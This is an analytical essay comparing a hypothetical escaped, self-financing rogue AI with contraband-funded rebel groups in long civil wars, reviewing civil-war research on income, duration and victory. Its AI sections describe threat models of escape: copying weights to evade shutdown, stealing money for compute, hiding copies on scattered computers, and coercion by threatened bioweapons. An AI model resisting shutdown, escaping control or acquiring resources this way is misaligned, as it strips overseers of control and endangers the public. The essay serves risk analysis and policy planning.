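# Persistent but undefeated rogue AI and the comparison with resource-funded rebel stalemates

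## The argument and the terms it uses

A persistent rogue AI is a hypothetical AI system that runs outside human control, pays for its own operation and survives attempts to shut it down, but never becomes strong enough to take power from people. Discussions of AI escaping control usually focus on whether it would take over or people would shut it down in time. Many civil wars, however, go on for years without either side winning. Rebels funded by drugs, gems or smuggling can fight for decades without getting near the capital or being defeated by the army. Similarly, an AI with its own income might survive because it is too scattered to wipe out, even though it is too weak to take over.

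### Civil wars, rebels and what rebels live on

A civil war is a war inside one state between its government and an organised group outside that government, the rebels. Counting such wars requires a stricter definition. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004), a political scientist at Stanford University, counts a conflict only if the rebels wanted to take over the government, take power in a region or force a change of policy. The fighting must also have killed at least 1,000 people in total and an average of at least 100 a year. At least 100 must have died on each side, a condition meant to exclude massacres of people who could not fight back. Fearon found 128 wars between 1945 and 1999 that met these criteria.

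The death toll matters for the comparison because a rebellion has to develop to some extent before it causes enough deaths to be listed as a civil war. *The Challenges of Next Gen Insurgency*, published by the US Army War College, argues that it was a mistake during the Cold War to think skilled insurgents were unstoppable, because most insurgencies fail to take hold. Statistics on long civil wars therefore describe rebels who had already survived the stage at which most fail, which a newly escaped AI would not yet have done.

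Insurgency is the kind of rebellion most relevant to the comparison. *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (2016) defines it as an organised movement that uses armed violence to overthrow a government, often while hiding among civilians and relying on them for support. That reliance separates insurgents from terrorists, who depend mainly on a tight network of professionals. A rogue AI would have no villages to hide in, so much of the comparison depends on whether the world's ordinary computers could give it similar cover and support.

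Some rebels pay for their fighters' food, weapons and wages with money from lootable resources, which are goods that a small, unskilled armed group can extract or seize and then sell. The standard examples are opium, coca and alluvial diamonds, which anyone with a shovel and a sieve can dig from river gravel. Oil under the seabed is not lootable, since it takes capital and engineers to reach. Contraband finance, the variable that Fearon coded for each war, is the income that rebels earn by producing or trafficking lootable resources.

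### Rogue AI, its weights and its compute

Most of the AI systems at issue are agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model inside a software loop, in which the model plans a step, the software carries it out with whatever tools it has and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. Such a system can work through a long task without a person directing each step.

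A model's weights are a file of numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful output. They hold what the model has learned, so running the model somewhere else requires copying them. Running it anywhere also takes compute, meaning computer chips and time on them, which costs money whether the user owns or rents the chips. An AI is self-financing if it earns or steals at least enough to pay for compute and the other costs of keeping itself going.

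Authors differ over what makes an AI rogue. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to any system that pursues goals against human interests, which would include one still running on its developer's servers. The comparison with rebels needs a narrower definition, so here a rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of its copies, that runs outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to run it and pursues aims they reject. The word "aims" need not imply an inner life. Reid and colleagues use such words to describe patterns of behaviour, so an agent "plans" when it produces output that people would associate with planning if a human had produced it.

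*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction from the perspective of those who would have to detect such a system. It profiles a power-seeking agent that escapes the place where it was running and acquires resources by itself, and distinguishes it from an agent that an institution has properly deployed but that gradually exceeds its brief. Only the escaped agent resembles a rebel band, because the deployed agent draws on its host's budget and needs no income.

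Bollinger and colleagues also point out that an agent's abilities increasingly depend on the computing power used while it runs, and that a few cloud companies supply most of the computing power that runs the most capable models. An escaped agent might therefore carry no weights of its own and instead pay to query a model on a company's servers. Such an agent would be easier to start and also easier to stop, because the company could close the account. The comparison with rebels fits best where the AI holds its own weights and can move them.

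All of this remained largely hypothetical in the first half of 2026. In February the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries, reported that AI systems had shown an ability to evade shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. In one experiment, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a real case of the kind they were trying to detect, though they thought the gap in capability was closing fast. AI abilities change within months, so both judgements date quickly.

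### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Takeover means that a rogue AI gains lasting control that humans cannot reverse. It corresponds only loosely to rebel victory, because rebels who capture the capital have won even if they lose it ten years later.

A stalemate is a period in which neither side can disarm the other. Fearon starts from the same idea, that civil wars last when neither side can disarm its opponent, though he admits this is close to a tautology. The two sides need not be evenly matched. The government may hold every city and the rebels only a few valleys, but it is still a stalemate if the army cannot clear the valleys. The definition also leaves open why the stronger side fails. An AI might survive because nobody can find all its copies, or because people are afraid to attack it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes an example of the second case, a hypothetical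 system that shows it can make a highly lethal and contagious bioweapon and threatens mutual destruction. Only an AI that survives by being hard to find resembles smugglers in the hills.

Suppression to a low level means that the weaker side is still active, but its attacks have dwindled, its income has shrunk, and most people can ignore it. Suppression and stalemate can coincide, as when an army has driven a rebel band into the forest and cannot find it there. Suppression occurs without stalemate when the army could defeat the band but does not think it worth doing.

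Eradication means removing every running copy of the AI and every stored copy from which it could restart. This is a much stricter standard than anyone applies to rebels. Fearon treats a civil war as over after a military victory, wholesale demobilisation, or a truce or peace agreement followed by two years of peace. None of these requires every fighter to be dead or in prison, and a rebel movement cannot restart from a stored copy. An AI could therefore be defeated by the usual standards of civil war, and go years without any activity that anyone noticed, but still not be eradicated. The claim that people could not eradicate a rogue AI is weaker than it sounds, because it could be true even if they had almost won.

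A rebel group can go undefeated without winning. The rebels in northeast India survived for decades but came no closer to ruling India. Fearon dates the conflict there from 1952 and places it among the wars that are highly persistent but "so small as to verge on banditry".

The Muslim insurgency in the southern Philippines illustrates the difference between "suppressed" and "gone". Killing there stayed very low for some years in the 1980s, possibly as many as five, and there was no peace treaty to explain it. Fearon found it hard to decide whether to call such a lull the end of a war or a pause in which one side recovers its strength. The answer depends on what the fighters intend, which outsiders seldom know.

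A similar confusion about AI appears in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. Its author recalls a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI went rogue so openly that the players, including former officials, had every server in the world unplugged. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a handful of computers. Most of the players agreed afterwards that it would probably find a way to expand from there. The exercise is evidence only of what its players found plausible, but it does show how naturally people move from "some of it survived" to "we lost", a step that needs an argument.

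### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument from civil war to rogue AI runs as follows.

1. Lootable income makes rebellions last longer without making them win more often.
2. It has this effect because it raises the rebels' ability to survive more than their ability to conquer.
3. A self-financing rogue AI would have income of the same kind, and the same gap between surviving and conquering.
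4. So such an AI would not take over, and its opponents would not eradicate it.

Step 1 is a claim about the historical record, and researchers can test it by comparing wars. Fearon reports that conflicts in which rebels draw major funding from contraband tend to be long. Whether such rebels also win less often is a separate question that needs its own evidence. Step 2 explains the pattern, and it could be wrong even if the pattern is real. For instance, contraband might happen to come from remote areas where any rebellion would be hard to put down. The comparison depends on this explanation, because a correlation between opium and long wars is relevant to software only if its cause could also operate on software.

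Step 3 contains the analogy, which depends on two claims that could fail separately. The first is that an AI's earnings would be similar to a rebel's. They might differ, for example because a company can freeze an account faster than an army can burn a poppy field. The second is that money would add more to an AI's power to hide than to its power to attack, as it does for rebels. A rebel commander can buy more rifles, but he still has to recruit men to carry them and hold them together under fire. An AI could spend the same money on compute to run more copies of itself. If the extra copies add as much to its power to attack as to its power to hide, the analogy fails.

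The conclusion in step 4 is also more definite than the premises allow. Findings about civil wars are averages over many conflicts, and some rebels with contraband income win while others lose. At most, the first three steps could support the claim that a long period without a winner is more likely with a self-financing AI than with one that has no income.

Even if the argument succeeds, two questions remain. The first is whether a rogue AI that persists without taking over would do grave harm. It might steal, sabotage and kill on a large scale for many years, or it might be a nuisance on the level of ordinary cybercrime. The second is whether persistence eventually leads to takeover. A low chance of winning in any one year can add up over thirty years, and an AI that survives may grow stronger.

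### Earlier versions of the comparison

This argument appears to have no standard published statement, so the version here is a reconstruction. Its first two steps come from political science, and the other two come from writing about loss of control over AI.

The closest published work is *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. It uses the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a lottery over a stock of resources, part of which the fighting destroys. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and the fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Each side can then expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from war, or 0.8 between them. A settlement would leave the whole to divide, so some settlement is better for both. They fight anyway if they disagree about the odds or cannot trust each other to keep a deal,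 and Goldstein thinks both problems are especially likely between humans and AIs.

Goldstein does consider civil war. AI systems with no government of their own might fight one inside a human state, perhaps as guerrillas, and even poorly coordinated systems could together disrupt the government. He worries most about weak states, where a successful rebellion could produce an AI state. But his model treats war as a lottery that always has a winner. It explains why a war starts, but not how long it lasts or how income during the fighting affects it. Goldstein also limits his subject to AIs of roughly human-level power, because he thinks much weaker systems would pose little risk. An AI that can survive but not conquer may fall at or below the bottom of that range, and whether it would pose as little risk as he supposes is the same question that persistence raises.

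*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes almost the same income as step 3 but draws the opposite conclusion. It compares an AI at large with a rogue state, using the example of North Korea, whose government has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. An AI could use the same methods, spread copies of itself across scattered data centres and put the stolen money into more ambitious projects. The paper warns that people might never regain control after the release of a single powerful system. This conclusion depends partly on the choice of comparison. North Korea already has a territory and an army, so its stolen money adds to an existing power to threaten others, while a band of diamond smugglers starts with much less to build on.

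### What depends on the answer

If this conclusion is right, an AI could escape, earn money and defy its pursuers for years without ever taking over, which would reassure people who fear a takeover. But there may also never be a point when anyone can declare the problem over, which would alarm people who expect engineers to shut down the affected servers and life to return to normal.

Governments would also have to prepare differently. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that defence planning has traditionally focused on human opponents, both states and armed groups, and has overlooked self-directed AI systems. If an escape is likely to end in takeover, nearly all the effort should go into preventing the escape and acting within the first days. If a long stalemate is more likely, there is also a case for funding, over decades, the slower work that states do against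 smugglers and insurgents, such as tracing money and guarding likely targets.

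## What civil war studies find about income, duration and victory

The first step of the argument is that rebels with lootable income fight longer wars but do not win more often. The evidence about duration is fairly strong, but the evidence about victory is much thinner and does not fully support the phrase "prolongs rather than wins".

### How much longer the wars last

Of the 128 civil wars on Fearon's list, a quarter lasted two years or less and a quarter lasted at least twelve. Fearon sorted the wars by duration to find out what the long ones had in common, and one pattern was contraband finance. He searched published accounts of each war for signs that the rebels relied heavily on contraband, and found 17 wars in which they did.

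Ten of these 17 wars were still going on when the data ended in 1999, so their full length is unknown. Leaving out unfinished wars would remove the longest cases, and counting only their years so far would make them look too short. Fearon instead fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for lifetimes, to the data. This method treats an unfinished war as one that lasted at least as long as it had by 1999, and uses the shape of the curve to estimate how long such wars would last in total.

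On this estimate, the median contraband-financed war lasts 28.1 years, against 6.0 years for all other wars. The means are 48.2 and 8.8 years, and the first is nearly as long as the whole period Fearon studied. The contraband figures are partly projections, because many of these wars had begun recently. Ross (2006), in *A Closer Look at Oil, Diamonds, and Civil War*, counted eight wars with contraband funding that began after 1988, so none of them had lasted more than about eleven years by the end of 1999.

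The comparison with all other wars also exaggerates the gap. Those other wars include most of the 22 that grew out of coups or popular revolutions, which had a median length of only 2.1 years. Fearon therefore ran a regression that held four other features constant:

- whether the war began with a coup or revolution;
- whether it took place in Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union;
- whether sea or foreign territory separated the rebels from the capital;
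- whether it was a "sons of the soil" war, in which an ethnic minority on the edge of a country typically fights settlers from the majority and the state that backs them.

With these features held constant, contraband finance multiplied the expected length of a war by about 2.6. A war with contraband finance and none of the other features had an estimated median length of 19.8 years (95% confidence interval 10 to 39.1), compared with 7.7 years (6 to 9.9) for a war with none of the five features. The intervals are wide enough that the true difference could be modest or very large. The multiplier stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 when Fearon added other possible causes one at a time, such as income per head, population or ethnic diversity.

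Wars can also last a long time without contraband finance. Sons-of-the-soil wars lasted even longer than contraband-funded ones, with an estimated median of 23.9 years, and only four of the 21 on the list also had contraband finance. A war's age is also a poor guide to whether it will continue indefinitely. In the raw data, wars become slightly less likely to end with each passing year, but this reverses once Fearon controls for the five features. The raw pattern probably appears because the kinds of war that tend to be short end early, leaving mostly the kinds that tend to last, which makes age itself look like a cause of persistence.

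Fearon chose his five features by looking at which wars were long, so a regression on the same wars was likely to find strong relationships. He says in a footnote that he should have set aside a random third or half of the wars to check the patterns. A separate set of data is therefore a better test.

Conrad, Greene and colleagues (2019), in *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration*, provide something close to one, although their period overlaps with Fearon's in the 1990s. They studied 195 conflicts from 1990 to 2009, each between one government and one rebel group. For every year of each conflict, they recorded whether the group earned enough from natural resources to meaningfully help it fight. They counted timber, cocoa, coffee and oil as well as drugs and gems.

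Conflicts lasted 2.9 years on average when the rebels had no such income and 5.71 years when they had it. These figures are much lower than Fearon's, partly because Conrad and colleagues treat a conflict as over once a year passes with fewer than 25 battle deaths. They also estimated the chance that a conflict would end in a given year if it had lasted until then. That chance was about 42% lower when the rebels had resource income, with their strength, foreign intervention, population and several other factors held constant.

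The two studies define wars, income and endings differently but agree on the direction of the relationship. Neither estimates its size precisely. A factor of about two is a reasonable summary of the newer and broader data, and Fearon's estimate is somewhat higher.

### Smuggling and extortion

Conrad and colleagues also asked whether it matters how rebels earn their money. They define smuggling as secretly moving goods within a country or across borders, or protecting others who do. Extortion, in their definition, is using violence or threats to make money from production, for instance by demanding a share from miners, coca growers or an oil company. Some groups do both, as the Taliban did with opium.

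Conflicts in which the rebels smuggled lasted 6.14 years on average. In a model that included both smuggling and extortion, smuggling was associated with about a 41% lower chance of the conflict ending in any given year. Extortion was associated with about a 22% lower chance, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Each additional resource that a group smuggled was associated with a further drop of about 31%. Conrad and colleagues conclude that smuggling accounts for the link between resources and long wars. They attribute this to mobility, because rebels can move a smuggling route, but not a mine, when soldiers arrive.

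There is good evidence that smuggling is associated with longer conflicts, but weaker evidence that extortion is not. Tested alone, extortion was associated with significantly longer conflicts. When the model includes both activities, the margin of error for extortion runs from roughly halving the yearly chance that a conflict ends to raising it by a fifth. The estimates for smuggling and extortion differ by about as much as the uncertainty in that difference, so extortion could have a similar effect that the data are too sparse to show. In a further test on particular goods, extorting mineral production was also associated with longer conflicts.

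Fearon's variable covers certain goods, chiefly drugs and gems, whereas Conrad and colleagues focus on how rebels make money from a good. Rebels can fund a rebellion with cocoa or coffee if someone can smuggle it past customs. An AI would not sell opium or diamonds, so the comparison between AI and rebels is more likely to hold if the method of earning matters more than the commodity.

### How often rebels win

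Judging whether income helps rebels win requires knowing how often they win without it. In *Civil war termination*, Fearon and Laitin (2008) classified how civil wars since 1955 ended. They separated wars for control of the central government from wars for control of a region, because rebels who want to rule the country must defeat the government, while separatists win if they can hold their region against it.

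| How the war ended | Wars for the central government | Wars for a region |
|---|---|---|
| Government military victory | 31 (44%) | 23 (48%) |
| Small concessions to the rebels | 9 (13%) | 6 (12%) |
| Shared power, or substantial regional autonomy by agreement | 9 (13%) | 11 (23%) |
| Foreign forces ended or suppressed the fighting | 4 (6%) | none |
| Rebel military victory | 17 (24%) | 8 (17%) |
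| All wars that had ended | 70 | 48 |

Overall, rebels won by force in 25 of 118 wars, or about one in five. Fearon and Laitin were struck by how well rebels had done, given the stakes. They add that this rate covers only rebellions that grew into civil wars, and that the rate among all would-be rebels is surely much lower.

A list of drug-funded insurgencies that never took the capital proves little, because about four in five rebel groups fail to win by force, whatever their funding. To show that contraband income doesn't change the odds of victory, researchers would have to compare rebels who had it with rebels who did not, and there are few finished wars to compare. Only seven of Fearon's 17 contraband-financed wars had ended by 1999. If the rebels in those seven wars won at the ordinary rate, one or two victories would be expected, but none or three could easily occur by chance.

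The ten unfinished wars do not settle the matter either, because their outcomes were not yet known. Fearon lists Angola and Sierra Leone among the unfinished wars in which diamonds played a part. Both governments took back resource-rich areas in the early 2000s, soon after his data ended.

### What "no link to victory" means

The most direct evidence on victory comes from a further analysis by Conrad and colleagues of how conflicts ended. They found no significant relationship between resource income and the chance that a conflict ended in a peace agreement or in total victory for one side. But resource income, especially from smuggling, made conflicts significantly less likely to fade out, which they define as falling below 25 battle deaths in a year. Much of the extra length of resource-funded conflicts therefore seems to come from rebellions that keep going when others would have dwindled.

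Conrad and colleagues found no significant relationship between smuggling and rebel victory, which fits the picture of an opponent that is hard to get rid of and unable to win. Their conclusion that rebels who smuggle are "not more likely to win" is stronger than this result supports. Rebel victories are uncommon enough that a study of 195 conflicts could miss a moderate change in their frequency, so the finding does not show that income has no effect, and still less that it prevents rebels from winning.

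The category of total victory also includes victories by either side. If smuggling made rebels somewhat more likely to win and governments somewhat less likely to, the two changes could cancel out and leave the total number of victories the same. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to count rebel victories separately.

Fading out also overlaps with government success. Fearon and Laitin have no category for wars that fade out. They count a war as a government victory if the army suppresses the rebels until they can no longer fight at the level of a civil war. Some conflicts that Conrad and colleagues record as fading out would therefore count as government victories under Fearon and Laitin's rules. If smuggling makes fading out less common, it may also make government success less common, even though the rate of victory under the narrower definition does not change.

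There is also a difference between winning in a given year and winning eventually. Models of duration estimate chances per year of fighting, and a small yearly chance has longer to operate in a longer war. Suppose that a war has these chances of ending each year:

- 2% by rebel victory
- 4% by government victory
- 4% by settlement
- 20% by fading out

The total chance of a war ending is 30% a year, so the average war lasts 1 ÷ 0.30 = 3.3 years. Rebels win 2 out of every 30 wars that end, or about 7%. Suppose that smuggling halves the yearly chance of fading out to 10% and changes nothing else. The total falls to 20% a year, the average war lasts 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 years, and rebels win 2 out of every 20 wars, or 10%. The rebels are no more likely to win in any given year, but more of them eventually win because fewer give up or dwindle first. The government also wins more often, in 20% of wars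 instead of 13%.

These numbers are invented, and real chances change as a war goes on. But they show that "prolongs rather than wins" can mislead even if income only keeps rebels fighting. The phrase suggests that income makes rebels last longer but less likely to win, which none of these results shows.

### Findings that point the other way

According to Ross, Humphreys found in 2005 that wars tended to be shorter in countries with more diamonds, because one side was more likely to win militarily. If the same held for rebels' own diamond income, both parts of the argument's first step would fail.

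Humphreys, however, measured a country's diamond production, not its rebels' income from diamonds. National output combines alluvial diamonds with those from deep mines, which large firms and governments usually control. A government with rich mines can buy a better army and crush a rebellion sooner. His finding is therefore compatible with wars lasting longer when the rebels have the money. Still, it suggests that resources sometimes help decide wars and don't only prolong them.

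The location of resources also seems to matter. According to Conrad and colleagues, Lujala found in 2010 that conflicts last longer when there is oil, gas or gemstones in the area of the fighting. Resources in that area are a better guide to rebel income than a national total, but rebels do not necessarily profit from all of them.

Evidence from prices only indirectly supports the idea that money sustains rebellions. Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom found in 2004 that civil wars became shorter when the prices of a country's main commodity exports fell, which Conrad and colleagues suggest may be because lower prices reduced the rebels' income. Rebels rarely control world prices, so it is harder to argue that the length of the war caused the change in income. But a fall in export prices also reduces the government's revenue. Export figures are also a poor measure of what rebels earn. Ross points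 out that the usual data on primary commodity exports omit diamonds and other gemstones.

Who holds the resources may explain some of the disagreement. In case studies published in 2004, Ross found support for the idea that resources lengthen a war only if the weaker side controls them. This fits the main pattern, since the weaker side is usually the rebels. *Fueling rebellion* examines maritime piracy in civil wars, a useful test because rebels clearly profit from piracy and governments generally do not. But its findings suggest that piracy shortens wars when weaker rebel groups practise it and prolongs them when stronger groups do.

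Ross and the piracy study do not quite contradict each other, because Ross compares the two sides of a war, while the piracy study compares stronger rebels with weaker ones. Almost all rebels are weaker than the government they fight, but some are much weaker than others. The piracy result is still awkward for the comparison with AI, which concerns an opponent that remains weak and survives on its income. If piracy is typical of illicit income, the weakest rebels are the ones it does not help to last. But piracy is only one form of income, and Conrad and colleagues find that conflicts with smuggling last longer after controlling for rebels' strength.

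They also find that conflicts end sooner when rebels are better able to obtain arms. Money that made a rebel group a serious military threat might therefore shorten the war, through either a rebel victory or government concessions. The average effect of income probably combines its effects on groups that it merely kept alive and groups that it made stronger.

### Does income prolong wars, or do long wars produce income?

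Even a reliable link between income and duration would not show that income makes wars last longer, because rebels who survive longer also have more time to find buyers, bribe border guards and learn smuggling routes. Fearon himself suggests that drug traffickers and rebels may be such natural business partners that any group that avoids destruction for long enough will eventually move into the trade. He also calls his evidence tentative, because it is hard to know how much rebels depend on contraband. For example, he left out the IRA in Northern Ireland and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, although some accounts mention drug trafficking by both.

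The timing of rebels' income shows that the problem is real. Ross identified when contraband funding began in Fearon's 17 wars. Colombian insurgents began to profit from the drug trade in the mid-1980s, some twenty years into a war that Fearon dates from about 1963. In Angola, where the war began in 1975, the rebels turned to gems at the beginning of the 1990s. Fearon's variable does not change over time, so it counts the years before these groups relied on contraband as if contraband had funded them.

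The Angolan rebels turned to gems, and Cambodian rebels to gems and timber, because the end of the Cold War had cut off their foreign funding. In these cases the war clearly came before the contraband, but the new income may still have prolonged the fighting by replacing the lost funding. Ross concludes that contraband is the only measure of resources with a robust link to the duration of civil wars, but that it is not yet clear whether contraband funding makes them longer.

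Conrad and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using yearly data on income. A group that started smuggling in its tenth year counts as having no smuggling income for the first nine, so its early survival is not credited to smuggling. However, groups that are good at surviving may still be the ones that take up smuggling, and they might have survived without it.

To address this, the researchers used matching. They used each group's known characteristics, including how long it had already lasted, to estimate how likely it was to smuggle. They then compared groups that smuggled with similar groups that did not. The results were the same as before, whereas the difference in duration should have shrunk or disappeared if smuggling merely marked out older or stronger groups.

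Matching can only balance measured characteristics. Conrad and colleagues say they lacked good data on where rebel groups operate, so they could not tell which groups had a realistic chance to smuggle. A group near a poorly guarded border may find it easier both to smuggle and to escape the army. The results held when they controlled for the region of the world and for the distance between the fighting and the capital. This counts against the simplest version of the objection that contraband comes from places where any rebellion would be hard to defeat, although distance is a crude measure of how easily people can hide.

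Leadership is also hard to measure. Mokhtar Belmokhtar, who led several armed groups in the Sahel, earned the nickname "Mr. Marlboro" by smuggling cigarettes. He knew the region well, had married into important local families and had contacts among state officials. Those advantages would help a group smuggle, but they would also help it hide even if it never smuggled anything.

Conrad and colleagues offer another argument against reverse causation. Long-lived groups are more likely to practise extortion as well as smuggling, they reason, so if survival were driving the results, extortion should predict long conflicts too. This argument depends on a real difference between how smuggling and extortion relate to conflict duration, which their estimates do not firmly establish. Survival might also lead groups into smuggling more than into extortion, since smuggling depends on contacts that take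 time to build. The researchers describe their results as correlational.

### What the evidence supports

The evidence supports a more limited version of the first step. Among rebellions that have already become civil wars or smaller armed conflicts, those with substantial income from resources, especially from smuggling, tend to last about twice as long as those without it, and fewer of them fade out. The income probably explains some of the difference, but nobody has shown how much. Researchers have not detected a difference in how often these conflicts end in victory, but they cannot rule out that the income makes rebels more or less likely to win.

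## Why income can sustain a war without winning it

The second step of the argument is that lootable income helps rebels survive more than it helps them conquer. Political scientists have proposed several possible reasons, but most explain only why some rebels last or only why they fail to win.

### Surviving and attacking take different strengths

A government that loses power has lost the war, but rebels can lose battle after battle, go into hiding and come back. For this reason, *It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan, 2009) distinguishes rebels' power to target, which is the ability to hurt or defeat the stronger side, from their power to resist, which is the ability to evade or survive that side's attacks.

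Rebels who are strong enough to attack the government effectively can be expected to fight short wars, because they either win or frighten it into concessions. Wars should last longer when rebels can only resist defeat, because the government has little reason to offer anything to a group that barely threatens it, and the rebels will not disarm without concessions or protection from reprisals. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army that had failed to capture any significant city but that the government could not drive out of its rural strongholds.

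Defeating a small group of this kind takes careful policing more than battles, and policing depends on what local people are willing to reveal. An army can have far more men and guns than its enemy and still lack the information it needs to use them. *Introduction* (Weinstein, 2006), the opening chapter of a book on rebellion, describes a Ugandan village in 1981 where people had heard rumours of rebels in the forest. Soldiers came and demanded to know where the rebels were. When one man offered to lead them to a camp, they shot him from behind on the way and claimed that he was plotting an ambush.

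To test their argument, Cunningham and colleagues collected data on 404 pairs of a government and a rebel group, from 273 conflicts since 1945. They used pairs because groups in the same war can fare very differently. In the southern Philippines, one Muslim rebel group signed an autonomy agreement in 1996 while two others went on fighting. The researchers rated each group's strength relative to the government. To measure its power to resist, they recorded whether it had at least moderate control over some territory.

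They then estimated how each feature changed the chance that a conflict would end at any given moment. That chance was about three times as high when the rebels were stronger than the government as when they were weaker, and about 38% lower when the rebels controlled territory. Both estimates are imprecise. Given the standard error, the reduction for territorial control could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 55%. Territorial control was also almost uncorrelated with a group's ability to win battles or obtain weapons, which supports the idea that surviving and attacking are separate abilities.

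*It Takes Two* does not measure rebel income, so the claim that income mainly adds to the power to resist is an inference. It is plausible because the same sum of money may do more to keep a group alive than to help it win. Smuggling can support a group in hiding and, as Conrad and colleagues noted, is mobile. A group with several sources of income can also lose one and carry on. Conquest, however, requires large forces that can fight the army in the open, where the army can find them and hit back.

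But rebels can also spend money on weapons. The fortunes of the Afghan mujahedin, who were fighting a Soviet-backed government, improved dramatically when the United States and Pakistan sent them more arms. Rebels on the island of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea had to use weapons left over from the Second World War. In the data from *It Takes Two*, conflicts were more than six times as likely to end at any given moment when rebels were very good at obtaining arms. That estimate rests on very few cases, about 1.5% of the observations, but it agrees with what Conrad and colleagues found about access to arms.

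Cunningham and colleagues also examined how 288 of these conflicts ended, leaving out coups and colonial wars. The most common outcome was that the conflict faded out (39%), and rebels won 16%. Territorial control had no statistically significant relationship with the type of ending. The study therefore supports the claim that a secure base helps rebels last, but it does not show that rebels with one are less likely to win.

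As conflicts went on, the likelihood of a government victory fell faster than that of any other ending. After about three years, a typical conflict was roughly as likely to end in a rebel victory or an agreement as in a government victory. As with Fearon's raw data on duration, the easiest cases may have ended early, so this decline does not mean that the surviving rebels had grown stronger.

### Why the two sides do not settle

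A group that is hard to destroy could still make peace. Two sides may fight at first because they disagree about who would win, but Fearon doubts this can explain a war that has looked much the same for many years, since by then each side knows what the other can do. He built a mathematical model of how they might keep fighting anyway because the government cannot make a promise the rebels would believe.

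The model has two players, a central government and a region's leaders, who are the potential rebels. It runs in periods, which can be thought of as years.

1. In each year of peace, the government is either strong or temporarily weak. The chance that it is weak is written ε. An economic crash, a coup or the end of foreign aid could weaken it.
2. The government decides how much control over the region to keep and how much to give the regional leaders. Full control, including the region's taxes, is worth 1 per year.
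3. If the government is strong, another year of peace follows. If it is weak, the regional leaders can start a war.
4. In each year of war, the rebels win with probability α, the government wins with probability β, and otherwise there is a stalemate. A rebel victory gives the rebels the region permanently. A government victory brings back peace, but the regional leaders can rebel again the next time the government is weak.
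5. After a year of stalemate, each side chooses whether to continue. If the government stops, it loses the region. If the rebels stop, peace returns with the government in charge.

While the war lasts, the government receives a wartime income k_G and the rebels receive k_R. Each side's income is what it takes from the region minus what it spends on fighting, so it can be negative. Both sides also discount the future by a factor δ. If δ is 0.9, a payment of 1 next year is worth 0.9 today.

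A weak government would like to offer the region generous autonomy and avoid a long war, but the regional leaders know that it will recover and could then take the autonomy back. Their only protection would be the threat of another rebellion the next time the government is weak, which might be decades away. They therefore have a reason to fight while the government is still weak.

Fearon shows that constant conflict can then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. The government shares no power in peacetime, the rebels attack whenever it is weak, and both continue fighting after every stalemate. This requires two conditions:

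- for the rebels, k_R ≥ −δα/(1 − δ)
- for the government, k_G ≥ −δβ/(1 − (1 − ε)δ)

Each condition sets the largest loss a side will accept while it fights. A war under these conditions lasts 1/(α + β) years on average.

Suppose the rebels have a 1% chance of winning each year (α = 0.01), the government has a 4% chance (β = 0.04), and δ is 0.9. The average war lasts 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years. Victory would give the rebels 1 per year forever, starting next year, which is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 today. A 1% chance of that is worth 0.09. The rebels will therefore keep fighting even if it costs them up to 0.09 per year more than they earn.

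Now suppose the rebels have no chance of winning, so α is zero. The most they will accept losing per year is then also zero, so without income they would give up. But if smuggling brings in more than the fighting costs, k_R is positive and they continue. The same applies to a government whose forces profit from the region during the war. Both sides can then be stuck in a war that neither can win, even though some division of the region would leave both better off.

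### How income makes a deal harder

Fearon argues that income can prolong a war by making a settlement harder to trust, rather than by making rebels lose interest in peace. In his model, as in Goldstein's, some settlement is always better for both sides than war. But rebels who earn more during a war need a larger share of the region to make peace worthwhile. The more the government gives away, the more it gains by breaking its promise later, so the rebels have less reason to trust it.

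Roughly, peace is impossible when the least that each side would accept adds up to more than there is to share. Formally, this happens when δV_G + V_R is greater than 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the yearly discount factor. V_G is the total discounted value that a strong government can expect if the cycle of conflict continues. V_R is the same total for the rebels, starting when the government is weak. The right-hand side is the value of controlling the whole region forever, which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

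The earlier example shows how income from the war can rule out a lasting deal. Suppose also that the government has a 2% chance of being weak in any year of peace and earns nothing from the war. If the rebels earn 0.1 per year from the war, the left-hand side is about 9.3, so a lasting deal is possible. If they earn 0.3, it rises to about 10.7 and no deal can hold. Lasting deals become impossible once the rebels' income exceeds about 0.2, a fifth of what full control of the region would be worth.

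These results support the second step less than they first appear to. In the model, income affects whether the sides can avoid war but not how long a war lasts, since the formula for a war's length, 1/(α + β), does not include income. To connect income with duration, Fearon adds an assumption that is plausible but is not a result of the model, namely that unexpected events during a war are more likely to make a deal possible when the two sides' demands are closer together.

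The model also leaves out any effect of income on military strength. In reality, rebels could spend their income on weapons, which would raise α. If α rose from 0.01 to 0.04 in the example, the average war would shorten from 20 years to 12.5, and the rebels would be as likely as the government to win in any given year. The model therefore shows that income is enough to keep a hopeless war going, but not that a war stays hopeless when the rebels have income.

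Fearon presents the problem of trust as a conjecture that fits the historical record. To see what ends wars in practice, Fearon and Laitin examined how 30 randomly chosen conflicts ended. They found fairly strong support for the idea that wars commonly end when a change in foreign intervention shifts the balance of strength. New leaders on either side could have a similar effect. Income from diamonds or drugs might therefore also prolong a war, because rebels who have it are less exposed to a foreign government changing its mind and cutting off their funding.

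### Recruits and leaders who want the money

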